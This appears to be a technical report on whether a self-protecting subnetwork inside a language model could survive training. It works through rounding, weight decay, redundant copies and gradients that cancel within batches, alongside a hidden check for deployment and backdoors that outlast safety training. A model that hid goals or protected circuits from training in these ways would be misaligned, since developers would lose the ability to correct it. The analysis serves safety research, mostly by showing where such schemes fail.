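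Developers can remove the delay by rounding at random. A weight a quarter of the way from one BF16 value up to the next rounds up with probability one quarter, so on average the rounded weight follows the master copy. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, found that this made BF16 training converge as fast as training in FP16, whose values are eight times closer together. Without random rounding, 99.42% of BF16 weights were unchanged after the first step, compared with 95.35% in FP16.

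Many weights are unchanged even at the end of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% the same. In one model tracked during training, 72% of the weights never changed, and another 8% received updates that cancelled out.

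In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disputed both the measurement and the explanation. The earlier study had counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which missed real changes in small weights. With a test suited to BF16, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. Most of this stability disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so zero gradients could not have been the cause. They argued that rounding alone could not explain it either, since the optimizer keeps its averages in 32 bits. In their account, reinforcement learning concentrates its larger updates in certain parts of a given pre-trained model, and rounding hides the small updates elsewhere.

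The choice of optimizer strongly affects how many weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared four optimizers on the same reinforcement learning tasks. AdamW changed around 10% of the weights. SGD, with a much higher learning rate, changed between 0.02% and 0.46% and reached similar scores. Adding momentum to SGD barely affected how many weights changed, while RMSProp, which keeps only Adam's division, changed about as many as AdamW. They conjecture that the division enlarges small updates enough to survive rounding. They used the same tolerance of 0.00001 that Zhu and colleagues criticised, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the gap between SGD and AdamW is probably too large for the tolerance to explain.

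A self-protecting subnetwork could therefore come through reinforcement learning with most of its weights unchanged, particularly under SGD, without doing anything to protect itself. How much it changed would depend on which weights it used. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the runs changed many of the same weights. The updates also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, so a subnetwork that relied on those weights would be the least likely to change. Its behaviour could still change, because other weights determine its inputs and how the rest of the network uses its output.

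## Idle circuits under weight decay: how fast they erode, and when they do not

SGD and Adam do not change a weight whose gradient stays at zero, but weight decay still shrinks it. In forum discussions of deceptive models, some people therefore expect regularization to remove any circuitry that does not lower the training loss. If they are right, a self-protecting subnetwork cannot survive until training ends by staying idle.

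A bolder version of the argument is that decay should also simplify a model's goals. Decay should simplify a network wherever this does not raise the loss, so a hidden goal should drift towards one that takes less weight to represent. The same pressure would apply to a well-aligned model, which might end up with a simple proxy for the goal its developers intended. Both arguments depend on how fast decay works and on how little use is enough to protect a weight from it.

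### How fast an idle weight shrinks

AdamW multiplies each weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ at every step. If a weight receives no gradient and any leftover momentum has died away, nothing else moves it. After $T$ steps its value is

$$w_T = w_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx w_0\, e^{-D}, \qquad D = \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

The total decay $D$ depends only on the decay strength and the sum of the learning rates. Batch size, clipping and Adam's two moving averages make no difference, because AdamW applies decay separately from all of them. An idle weight halves in about 25,700 steps at the peak learning rate of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, with a decay of 0.1. Muon uses the same decay factor, but it can also move an idle weight whose neighbours receive gradients.

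A circuit usually fades faster than its weights. If a signal enters a neuron through one matrix and leaves through another, its strength is proportional to the product of two weights, so it falls as $e^{-2D}$. (A saturated unit can hide this at first, because its output hardly changes until its incoming weights have lost most of their size.)

### Tokens that never appeared

Language models contain some weights that are idle by accident. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and uses the row only when the token appears in the input. Tokenizers often include tokens that never occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) pointed out that only weight decay affects the input rows of such tokens, so these rows should tend towards zero. The paper used small row norms to find poorly trained tokens.

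In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the decay formula on OLMoE, an open language model. OLMoE trained on 5.13 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, which gives a $D$ of 26 to 27. In the finished model, 251 rows had nearly vanished, and 250 of them had norms between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 26.3.

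None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The sample covered less than 0.01% of the full run, so the tokens could have appeared elsewhere in it. But the rows could hardly have ended up so close together if some had received updates. The one exception had a norm of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and its token may have appeared during training.

Many of these models have a separate output table for predicting the next token. Every row in it receives a gradient at each step, because the model has to assign a low probability to tokens that do not come next. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input rows from many models, and 92% still had output rows of ordinary size. Decay normally applies to both tables, so the gradient explains the difference.

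### Pre-training erodes, fine-tuning hardly does

Decay is much weaker after pre-training. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,681 examples of harmful answers to study defences against learning from them. They used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.01 and batches of 32. Three passes through the data take about 440 steps, and under their linear schedule the average learning rate is half the peak.

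The table compares these settings with two pre-training runs. For DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, it assumes 420,000 steps at an average of half the peak rate, which is probably too low.

| Training run | Total decay D | Left of one idle weight | Left of a product of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, pre-training | 26.3 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²³ |
| DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, pre-training | 5.7 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
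| Settings of Grant and colleagues, fine-tuning | 0.000022 | 99.998% | 99.996% |

At the peak rate of this fine-tuning run, an idle weight would take about 7 million steps to halve. In their actual run, Grant and colleagues froze all the original weights, so none of them decayed, and trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA).

Rounding can also stop weight decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, a decay multiplier within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 rounds to exactly 1. In reinforcement learning with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay of 0.01, the multiplier would be $10^{-8}$ below 1, so decay would never change the stored weights. At the same learning rate, a decay of 0.1 would shrink an idle weight, but by only 0.1% in 10,000 steps.

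A circuit that forms late in pre-training also loses much less. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the whole run, the last tenth of the steps contains only 1% of the summed learning rates. Even with a total $D$ of 26.3, a weight that became idle at the start of that last tenth would keep 77% of its size.

In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020) saw a similar effect of timing in image classifiers. When they turned decay on only after epoch 50, the weights took many more epochs to shrink to the size of those in networks trained with decay throughout.

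The erosion argument therefore applies mainly to circuits that are idle for much of pre-training. A circuit that helped with pre-training and became idle only during safety training would keep almost all of its strength. Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, have survived later safety training in language models. These figures suggest that weight decay would not have removed them, but don't show why the rest of the training failed to remove them.

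### How little use keeps a weight alive

Decay removes a weight only if gradients do not rebuild it. Under AdamW, a weight holds steady when the optimizer's average push away from zero equals the pull of decay. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, this takes an average push of only 0.002 times the learning rate per step.

A single gradient can supply that push for a long time. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam moves a weight by about 5.8 learning rates in total after an isolated gradient, so this weight needs one useful gradient every

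$$\frac{5.8}{\lambda w} = \frac{5.8}{0.1 \times 0.02} = 2{,}900 \text{ steps}$$

With batches of 75.5 million tokens, that is once in about 219 billion tokens. This calculation is original to this report and assumes that every gradient pushes the weight to be larger, that the weight gets no gradient at other times, and that Adam's $\varepsilon$ is negligible. If the weight instead receives noise at every step, the useful part of the gradient has to average about 0.2% of the noise's standard deviation.

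A rarely used circuit is much harder to sustain under plain SGD. The gradient itself has to average 0.002 to sustain the same weight, so a gradient of 0.01 would have to arrive every five steps. Adam's division by recent gradient size makes it harder for a subnetwork to avoid change by keeping its gradients tiny, but it also lets a rarely used circuit withstand decay.

Stronger decay still harms abilities a model rarely needs. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) trained language models on film reviews with a decay of 0.1 and of 1.0, and compared the loss on common and rare tokens. At the higher setting, the models performed worse on rare tokens, but the average training loss barely changed, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the damage. A decay of 1.0 is ten times the usual setting, and would shorten the interval at which a circuit needs useful gradients from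 2,900 steps to 290.

Idle weights that are shared with something useful keep their size but not necessarily their content. Some models use a single table for both input and output embeddings, so the row of an unseen token still gets a gradient at each step. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 open model repositories and tested whether ordinary text could produce the tokens with near-zero rows. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with shared tables.

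However, the gradient that keeps unused rows in shared tables from shrinking can also push them in similar directions. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared the embeddings of 99 deliberately unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models, which use shared tables. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the pre-trained 1-billion-weight model, the average similarity was 0.79 between unused tokens and 0.06 between used ones. In the 27-billion-weight model, the figures were 0.29 and 0.01. Similarly, if a hidden circuit shared weights with useful circuits, training could change those weights to suit the useful ones.

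### A check that moves around the network

A hidden circuit might also avoid decay by having no fixed location. Suppose a model learns to run small programs using a series of similar circuits that each execute one line. A check for whether the model has been deployed could then run in different circuits on different inputs, depending on how long earlier loops took. All of these circuits would also execute useful code, so gradients would sustain them.

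Critics of this idea replied that decay would still act on any weights that set the location, and that nothing in training would favor scattering the check. The program example answers both points fairly well, because a model might learn to run programs for ordinary reasons, and the location would then vary without any special weights to set it.

But the network also has to store the program. The instruction for what to do after deployment never affects the training loss, so any weights that store only that instruction are idle, wherever it would run. Training does maintain part of the check for deployment, because a false alarm on training data would raise the loss. But it only maintains the check's ability to answer "no". Decay can still weaken the weights that would recognise deployment, because a check too weak to recognise it would perform just as well in training.

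### An L2 penalty inside Adam

With Adam, an L2 penalty removes idle weights much faster than AdamW's decay does. An idle weight's only gradient is the penalty term $\lambda w$, and Adam divides that gradient by its recent size. Even a very weak penalty therefore moves the weight towards zero in steps of nearly the full learning rate.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight of 0.02 is 200 full steps from zero. The divisor lags a little as the gradient shrinks, so with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ the weight takes roughly 240 steps to get there. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a few percent of the weight remains after 400 steps. AdamW with a decay of 0.1 would remove only 0.2% of the weight in 200 steps.

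A weight that has just become idle erodes slowly at first, because Adam's divisor still reflects its earlier, larger gradients. If those gradients were typically 0.001 and the penalty's gradient is 0.000002, the divisor takes about 240 steps to fall to the size of the penalty's gradient with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, and about 12,400 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this effect can remove much of a network. They trained a classifier with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes instead of 10. They counted the filters (units that detect a pattern anywhere in an image) that no longer responded to any training image. The table gives the results with the penalty or decay set to 0.0001.

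| Method | Inactive filters, CIFAR-10 | Inactive filters, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 0% | 0% |
| Adam with separate weight decay | 40% | 3% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 71% | 47% |

Without any regularization, almost no filters became inactive under either optimizer. Removing the inactive filters did not change the test error.

Mehta and colleagues proposed two causes. First, Adam learned more selective filters, which respond to fewer images and so get gradients less often, while the regularizer acts on them at every step. Second, the L2 penalty shrinks these filters especially fast when they get little gradient. In a simulation of a single weight with weak random gradients, Adam with an L2 penalty reduced the weight faster than separate decay or SGD with a penalty. At their settings, with a penalty of 0.0001 and noise of 0.00001, Adam should shrink a small weight by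 about 1% per step, compared with 0.01% for the other two methods.

Further tests support this explanation. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose divisor keeps a long-term record of large gradients, cut the share of inactive filters on CIFAR-100 from 47% to 13%. Leaky ReLU, which lets a small gradient through when a unit is off, cut it only to 41%, so the filters had not simply become stuck at zero gradient. Raising the batch size from 20 to 160 also reduced the share of inactive filters, from 57% to 29%, because a selective filter is more likely to respond to at least one image in a larger batch.

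The effect depends on how much spare capacity a network has. The same network lost at most 0.2% of its filters on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, while VGG-16, a bigger network, lost about 7%.

Current language models mostly use separate decay, so these high rates of removal don't apply to them. Bjorck and colleagues found that separating decay helped mainly by keeping the penalty from dominating the real objective in Adam's averages. Separating decay made its strength easier to tune but didn't improve on the best results from a well-tuned penalty. A developer who wanted to clear out idle circuits could therefore go back to the L2 penalty with little loss in performance, at least on tasks like theirs. The CIFAR results suggest that this would also remove rarely used circuits that do useful work.

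### When two circuits do the same job

Weight decay can also favour one circuit over another when both lower the training loss. The best evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied small transformers that learned modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Grokking needed weight decay, and weaker decay delayed it considerably.

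*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended this work to other mathematical operations. In the run it describes, the sum of the squared weights peaked when the network had finished memorising, then fell as a general circuit formed. In a final phase called cleanup, the network lost the memorised solution. Weight decay favoured the general circuit because it achieved the same performance with a smaller sum of squared weights.

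*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) states the principle more generally. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a general one does not, so the general circuit is more efficient once the dataset is large enough. The paper suggests this also explains an earlier finding about induction heads, circuits that let a language model continue patterns from its prompt. Without weight decay, the model later replaced this ability with facts stored in its weights, but with decay the ability remained strong.

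A toy model, original to this report, shows why decay can remove the weaker circuit completely and how long this takes. Suppose each circuit's output is a constant times the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$. The smallest possible L2 penalty for a given product $p = uv$ is

$$\min_{uv = p}\ \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(u^2 + v^2\right) = \lambda |p|$$

The penalty is proportional to the output, so it is lowest when the more efficient circuit does all the work. (For a circuit with one trainable weight, the penalty is quadratic, and the cheapest arrangement divides the work between the two.) Let $r$ be the less efficient circuit's output as a fraction of what the other would produce with the same weights. Once the more efficient circuit does nearly all the work, SGD with decay reduces the other's output as

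$$e^{-2(1-r)D}$$

A useless circuit has $r = 0$ and fades as $e^{-2D}$, like any idle product of two weights, while an exact copy has $r = 1$ and does not fade. With OLMoE's $D$ of 26.3, a circuit that is 10% less efficient than its rival would fall to 0.5% of its strength, while one that is 1% less efficient would keep 59%. With a $D$ of 5.7, the 10% less efficient circuit would keep 32%. Adam could slow the fading further or stop it early, because its division enlarges the fading circuit's gradients.

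These results partly support the claim that goals drift. In a grokking network, the two circuits give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on new inputs, so decay changes the network's behaviour there. A hidden goal could change in the same way if another goal produced the same training behaviour with smaller weights. But the drift would be slow if the two goals needed weights of similar size, and fine-tuning would add almost nothing to it. Gradient descent would also have to find the other goal first. The size of the weights a goal needs depends on what the network already represents, so the goal with the smallest weights may not be the one people would call simplest.

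Very strong decay removes useful circuits too. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), networks trained with a weight decay of 20 fell to random guessing on both training and test data as their weights shrank towards zero. This happened only to networks that had already grokked. The paper attributes this to the gradients near the general solution, which depend more steeply on the weights and so weaken quickly as the weights shrink.

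### Spare copies

Weight decay also undermines the idea of protecting a circuit with a second copy, which is supposed to keep both copies' gradients at zero. A commenter on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggested this, but set regularization aside from the start.

The first objection was that gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so resistance to single changes guarantees nothing. This is weak because each weight moves according to its own gradient, and a zero gradient stays zero whatever the other weights do. The next reply concerned the gradient of $\min(x,y)$. If the output is the smaller of two signals, the circuit with the weaker signal receives the full gradient, so a second circuit does not shield it.

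The general proof against redundancy does not cover cases such as $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$, but weight decay still erodes the redundancy there. If both copies start at 1, decay shrinks them until their sum falls to 1. At the peak learning rate of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, this takes about 25,700 steps if each copy depends on one decaying weight, and about half as long if each depends on a product of two. The output does not change during this time, but the copies lose their spare capacity and the protection it provided.

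If the behaviour lowers the training loss, gradients hold the sum near 1 and the behaviour survives, though training can now change it. If it doesn't, both copies keep shrinking. Other arrangements can lose just one copy. For example, when the output is $\max(f_1, f_2)$, only the stronger copy gets a gradient, so if the behaviour is useful, that copy survives while the other fades.

### Normalised layers and large weights

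Some weights can shrink without changing what the network computes, because batch normalisation after a layer cancels changes in their overall size. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that one way weight decay acts is by raising the effective learning rate, meaning the relative change in the weights per step.

Bjorck and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers without decay and rescaling their weights after each epoch to the scale of those in networks trained with it. Rescaling alone roughly reproduced the effect of decay on accuracy. In such a layer, decay makes an idle circuit easier to change if it later receives a gradient, but doesn't weaken the circuit directly.

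This exemption is narrower in a transformer, where normalisation usually acts on a whole vector that many circuits contribute to. If one idle circuit's weights shrink and the others don't, its share of the vector falls. Normalisation layers also add a small constant to avoid division by zero, which limits how far they can compensate. When this constant is $10^{-6}$, a common value, normalisation stops restoring a vector once its typical entry is well below 0.001. If a vector of 2,048 numbers starts with norm 1, its typical entry falls to 0.001 when $D$ is about 3.1, a small part of OLMoE's total $D$.

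Decay also removes the protection that rounding can give to very large weights. At the peak learning rate of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, decay subtracts about 0.2 from a weight of 8,000 in one step, which is far too much for rounding to erase. The weight would shrink to 10 in about 250,000 steps.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, AdamW cannot hold a weight much above 10 for long. Each Adam step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$, while decay removes $\eta\lambda w$, so the two balance at $w = 1/\lambda$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AdamW as minimising the loss within this limit, though they note that nobody has proved it converges there. But in reinforcement learning with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, decay is too slow to bring an oversized weight down, so the protection could last.

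Developers usually use weight decay in language models for reasons that have little to do with removing circuits. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, concluded that it is never useful as an explicit regularizer. They found that in language models that see each example about once, decay acts like a change in the effective learning rate, which lowers the training loss, and also keeps training stable in 16-bit arithmetic. An image network trained with decay could still fit every training example perfectly.

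This is compatible with the OLMoE measurements. D'Angelo and colleagues studied why decay improves performance. Idle weights have no effect on training performance, so decay shrinks them only as a side effect. But developers who adopt decay to improve performance may also drop it where it causes problems. OLMo 2, for example, exempts its embeddings from decay, so the rows for unseen tokens don't shrink.

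### Cautious weight decay

Chen and colleagues proposed a change to weight decay that could have left idle circuits alone. Their method, cautious weight decay, shrinks a weight only when the optimizer is not trying to make it larger. With $u_t$ for the optimizer's update, the rule for each weight is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(u_t + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[u_t w_t \ge 0]\; w_t\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If $u_t$ and $w_t$ have the same sign, the update already moves the weight towards zero, and decay adds to it. If they have opposite signs, decay would work against the update, so the rule turns it off. In tests on language models with 338 million to 2 billion weights, the rule generally lowered the final loss with the optimizers AdamW, Lion and Muon.

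An idle weight has $u_t = 0$, so the product is zero, the condition holds, and the weight decays at the full rate. The erosion formula therefore applies unchanged. A weight whose updates have random signs decays at about half the usual rate.

Useful weights last longer because, after a single gradient that favours a larger weight, Adam's momentum keeps the same sign until it becomes too small for the computer to represent. The weight does not decay during this time, which is roughly 700 steps for a gradient of $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. A weight of 0.02 could then last about 3,600 steps between useful gradients instead of 2,900.

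Idle weights decay only because the code uses $\ge$ instead of $>$. With $>$, a weight with no update would never decay, though ordinary weights would behave almost exactly as before.

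## Gradients that cancel within a minibatch: what sampling noise does to a protected weight

An idle circuit avoids loss gradients but can't influence training. In a post for Conjecture, Millidge suggested that a subnetwork might stay active and still avoid updates by raising the loss on some examples and lowering it on others in the same batch, so that the gradients on its core weights average to zero.

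He didn't show how to construct this loophole, but he thought it would be the hardest to detect. Developers know where an architecture blocks gradients and can log which gradients they clip. But they can't tell from a small batch-average gradient alone whether the per-example gradients were small or were large and cancelled.

### Every weight has to balance

Suppose the subnetwork does harm on a fraction $f_A$ of the data and good on a fraction $f_B$, with average losses $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ on the two groups. Its weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ stay where they are, on average, only if

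$$f_A \frac{\partial \ell_A}{\partial \theta_i} + f_B \frac{\partial \ell_B}{\partial \theta_i} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

This says that the loss is stationary in each of these weights separately, which is much harder to arrange than a zero effect on the average loss. A small example, not taken from the literature, shows why. Let $u$ be the overall strength of the subnetwork, and let $a$ and $b$ set how strongly it acts on each group. If the groups are equally common, the subnetwork changes the average loss by

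$$\Delta L = \tfrac12 u a - \tfrac12 u b, \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta L}{\partial u} = \tfrac12 (a-b), \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta L}{\partial a} = \tfrac12 u, \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta L}{\partial b} = -\tfrac12 u$$

With $u = 1$ and $a = b = 0.1$, the harm and the good cancel exactly, so $u$ gets no gradient, but $a$ and $b$ do. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD brings $a$ to zero in about 20 steps and doubles $b$, which removes the harm while keeping the good.

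Millidge's general argument already covers this case, because under gradient descent a benefit on one path can't offset harm on another. To protect $a$ as well, the subnetwork would have to make $a$ helpful on some examples and harmful on others, and the weights that distinguish those examples would be exposed in the same way. Cancellation can protect the whole circuit only if the network has no weights that could separate the harm from the benefit.

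Ordinary training does produce such balances. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss on each training picture. Most pictures with a bright blue sky show planes, but some show other things, such as birds. Early in training the network can't tell birds from planes, so gradients from the plane pictures strengthen the rule "sky means plane" and gradients from the other sky pictures weaken it. The weights settle in a narrow valley where the two nearly cancel.

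The balance broke down as the valley sharpened. The weights swung across the valley, and the losses on the two groups rose and fell in alternation until the overall loss spiked. The pattern appeared in several image architectures and in transformers trained on text, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a new line. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the groups by eye and did not formally define them. A subnetwork that relied on such a balance would also lose its protection once the network learned to tell the two groups apart.

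### What a random batch leaves over

Even if the gradients cancel over the whole dataset, they rarely cancel within a batch. Suppose half of all examples give a weight a gradient of 1 and the other half give it −1. A random batch of 1,024 contains exactly 512 of each only about 2.5% of the time. Typically the count is off by 16, which leaves an average gradient of about 0.03 in one direction or the other. In general, if the gradient on a single example has a standard deviation of $s$, the noise in a batch of $M$ examples is

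$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Most networks process each example separately, so they have no information about the rest of the batch and can't correct for the imbalance, though batch normalisation is an exception. Language models have a partial way around this limit, because attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A subnetwork could in principle do harm at one token and compensate later in the same text, so that less of the cancellation depends on chance, but it would still need to balance the gradient on every weight.

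Repeated passes over a fixed dataset would also reduce the problem. If each pass contains every example once, under SGD the leftovers sum to almost zero by the end of the pass. But large language models are trained on most of their text only about once.

### Drift and spread over many steps

Let $\mu$ be a weight's mean gradient over all the data. After $T$ steps of SGD, the weight has moved by $-\eta \sum g_t$. The means of the gradients add up, and so do the variances, because the batches are independent. This gives

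$$\text{drift} = \eta\,\mu\,T, \qquad \text{spread} = \eta\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

The drift is the systematic movement against the gradient, and the spread is the standard deviation of the random movement around it. Momentum doesn't change either one over a long run, since it only delays each gradient's effect.

Adam's divisor $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is close to $\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$. When noise dominates, this is roughly $\sigma$, so

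$$\text{drift} \approx \eta\,T\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{spread} \approx \eta\sqrt{T}$$

The table shows both for 100,000 steps with a mean gradient of $10^{-6}$. The learning rate is 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and there is no weight decay.

| Batch noise σ | SGD drift | SGD spread | Adam drift | Adam spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
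| 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The ratio of drift to spread is $\mu\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ for both optimizers, but noisier gradients increase only the spread under SGD and reduce only the drift under Adam. A subnetwork with large gradients that nearly cancel would therefore be well protected from directed change under Adam, but it would still undergo the random walk. A spread of 0.03 is larger than a typical weight, about 0.02.

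Spreading a function over many weights would average out the damage if the weights moved independently, but the gradients of all the weights feeding one neuron contain the same error signal. If the same inputs are active each time the circuit runs, those weights move together and the damage adds up.

The learning rate and batch size set the strength of the random walk. When the learning rate varies, Adam's spread is $\sqrt{\sum \eta_t^2}$, so most of it comes from steps near the peak learning rate. For a single pass over a fixed amount of data at the same learning rate, a batch four times as large cuts the spread to a quarter under SGD and to a half under Adam. Fine-tuning causes very little random movement in the weights. For example, a 440-step run whose learning rate falls linearly from 0.00001 gives a spread of about 0.0001 under Adam.

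These formulas assume that the mean gradient stays the same as the weight moves. If the loss instead curves upwards around the balance point, with curvature $h$, the weight stays near it with a spread of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2h}} \ \text{ under SGD}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\eta\,\sigma}{2h}} \ \text{ under Adam}$$

With a learning rate of 0.0001, noise of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.01, Adam keeps the weight within about 0.002 of the balance point. So cancellation can hold a weight in place throughout training, but only if its current value is a local minimum of the loss. In the example with $u$, $a$ and $b$, the balance point is not a minimum.

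### Adam as a signal-to-noise rule

The formula for Adam's drift fits a common reading of Adam as a signal-to-noise rule, which moves a weight further when its gradients agree and less when they conflict. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, made this exact for the case where both running averages use the same constant, $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the correction for early steps, the size of Adam's step is

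$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_t^2 / m_t^2}}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \beta \cdot \text{running average of } (g_t - m_{t-1})^2$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is an estimate of the gradient's variance. They also proved that Adam's step can be written with a variance estimate of this form only if the two constants are equal. At the common settings of 0.9 with 0.95 or 0.999, this form only approximates Adam's step.

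Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models and found that equal constants gave the best or nearly the best results in most settings. They also tested Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient and ignores the noise. Adam needed three quarters of the training budget to match a carefully tuned Signum, so the variance term appears useful.

But the signal in this rule is the running average $m_t$, which also contains noise. Even if the true mean gradient is zero, $m_t$ is typically about $0.16\sigma$ when $\beta$ is 0.95, so Adam still takes steps of about 0.16 times the learning rate. Successive steps are similar because their averages overlap, and over many steps they build up to the full spread of $\eta\sqrt{T}$. The signal-to-noise reading is right about the drift, but Adam still moves a weight when its gradients are pure noise.

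Muon does not estimate variance, but it also gives each matrix an update of fixed overall size, so weaker noise does not reduce the weight's random walk either. Orvieto and Gower note that recent large-scale versions of Muon scale its updates to about the size of Adam's, which should make the spread similar.

### The balance with weight decay

Weight decay limits how far the random walk can go. Under AdamW, noise adds about $\eta^2$ to the expected square of a weight at each step, and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda$ times that square. The two balance when the typical size of the weight is

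$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, this is 0.022, close to the size of typical weights in real language models.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived this balance by treating training as pure noise. The name refers to how the overall length of a neuron's incoming weights settles while their direction keeps turning. The average turn per step depends only on the optimizer's settings, not on the size of the gradients. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier and a modified GPT-2 language model at constant learning rates, and the measured turning matched the prediction very well in layers where normalisation cancels the effect of changes in the weights' overall size. The turning was often close to the prediction in standard transformer layers too, although they lack this property.

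Because of this balance, a cancelling circuit fails differently from an idle one. Over 100,000 steps at these settings, decay would shrink an original weight of 0.02 to about 0.007 in either circuit. The idle weight would stay at that smaller value, but the weight with cancelling gradients would also have gained a random part of about 0.021. Its size would therefore look normal even though most of it was noise.

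Kosson and colleagues also found that weights fall out of this balance late in training. The equilibrium size shrinks as the learning rate falls, and decay is too slow to shrink the weights to match. The weights are then larger than the equilibrium predicts and turn more slowly, so a cancelling circuit that formed late would lose less. Developers often exempt biases from decay, and then only the loss limits their random walk.

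### Collapse towards simpler networks

Noise can also shrink weights without weight decay. If a random process repeatedly multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average stays the same, but the typical value falls towards zero because one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original.

Something similar happens when a signal passes through two weights, $u$ and $v$, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Suppose the training loss favours a larger product $uv$ with mean strength $\mu$ and batch noise $\sigma$. Each step of SGD then multiplies $u+v$ by $1 + \eta\mu - \eta\xi$, where $\xi$ is the noise, and the logarithm of $u+v$ changes on average by

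$$\eta\mu - \tfrac12\eta^2\sigma^2$$

The pair fades away if

$$\mu < \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2} = \frac{\eta\,s^2}{2M}$$

even though the average gradient favours making it stronger. With a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, any signal weaker than 0.0005 is lost, and a pair with no signal at all halves in about 14,000 steps. A cancelling subnetwork has a tiny mean gradient and large noise, so it is a natural candidate for this kind of decay.

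Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, proved a general version of this. They studied sets of weights that SGD can never leave once it enters, whatever the learning rate or batch size. In one such set, all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and in another, two neurons are identical. They showed that noise can pull the weights towards such a set even when it is a saddle point or a local maximum of the training loss. The ratio of learning rate to batch size determines how strongly the loss can push the weights away before the noise no longer pulls them in.

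They then looked for the effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were under 10% of the largest in its layer, and grouped neurons that were nearly identical. Several layers contained large groups of near-copies. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons, as predicted. Changing the batch size had complicated effects that the simple ratio does not explain.

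Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but the number of independent neurons kept falling if training continued at that rate. The longer Chen and colleagues waited before cutting the rate to 0.01, the better the final test accuracy. A long period at a high learning rate should therefore harm a subnetwork that depends on cancellation, even after the loss has levelled off.

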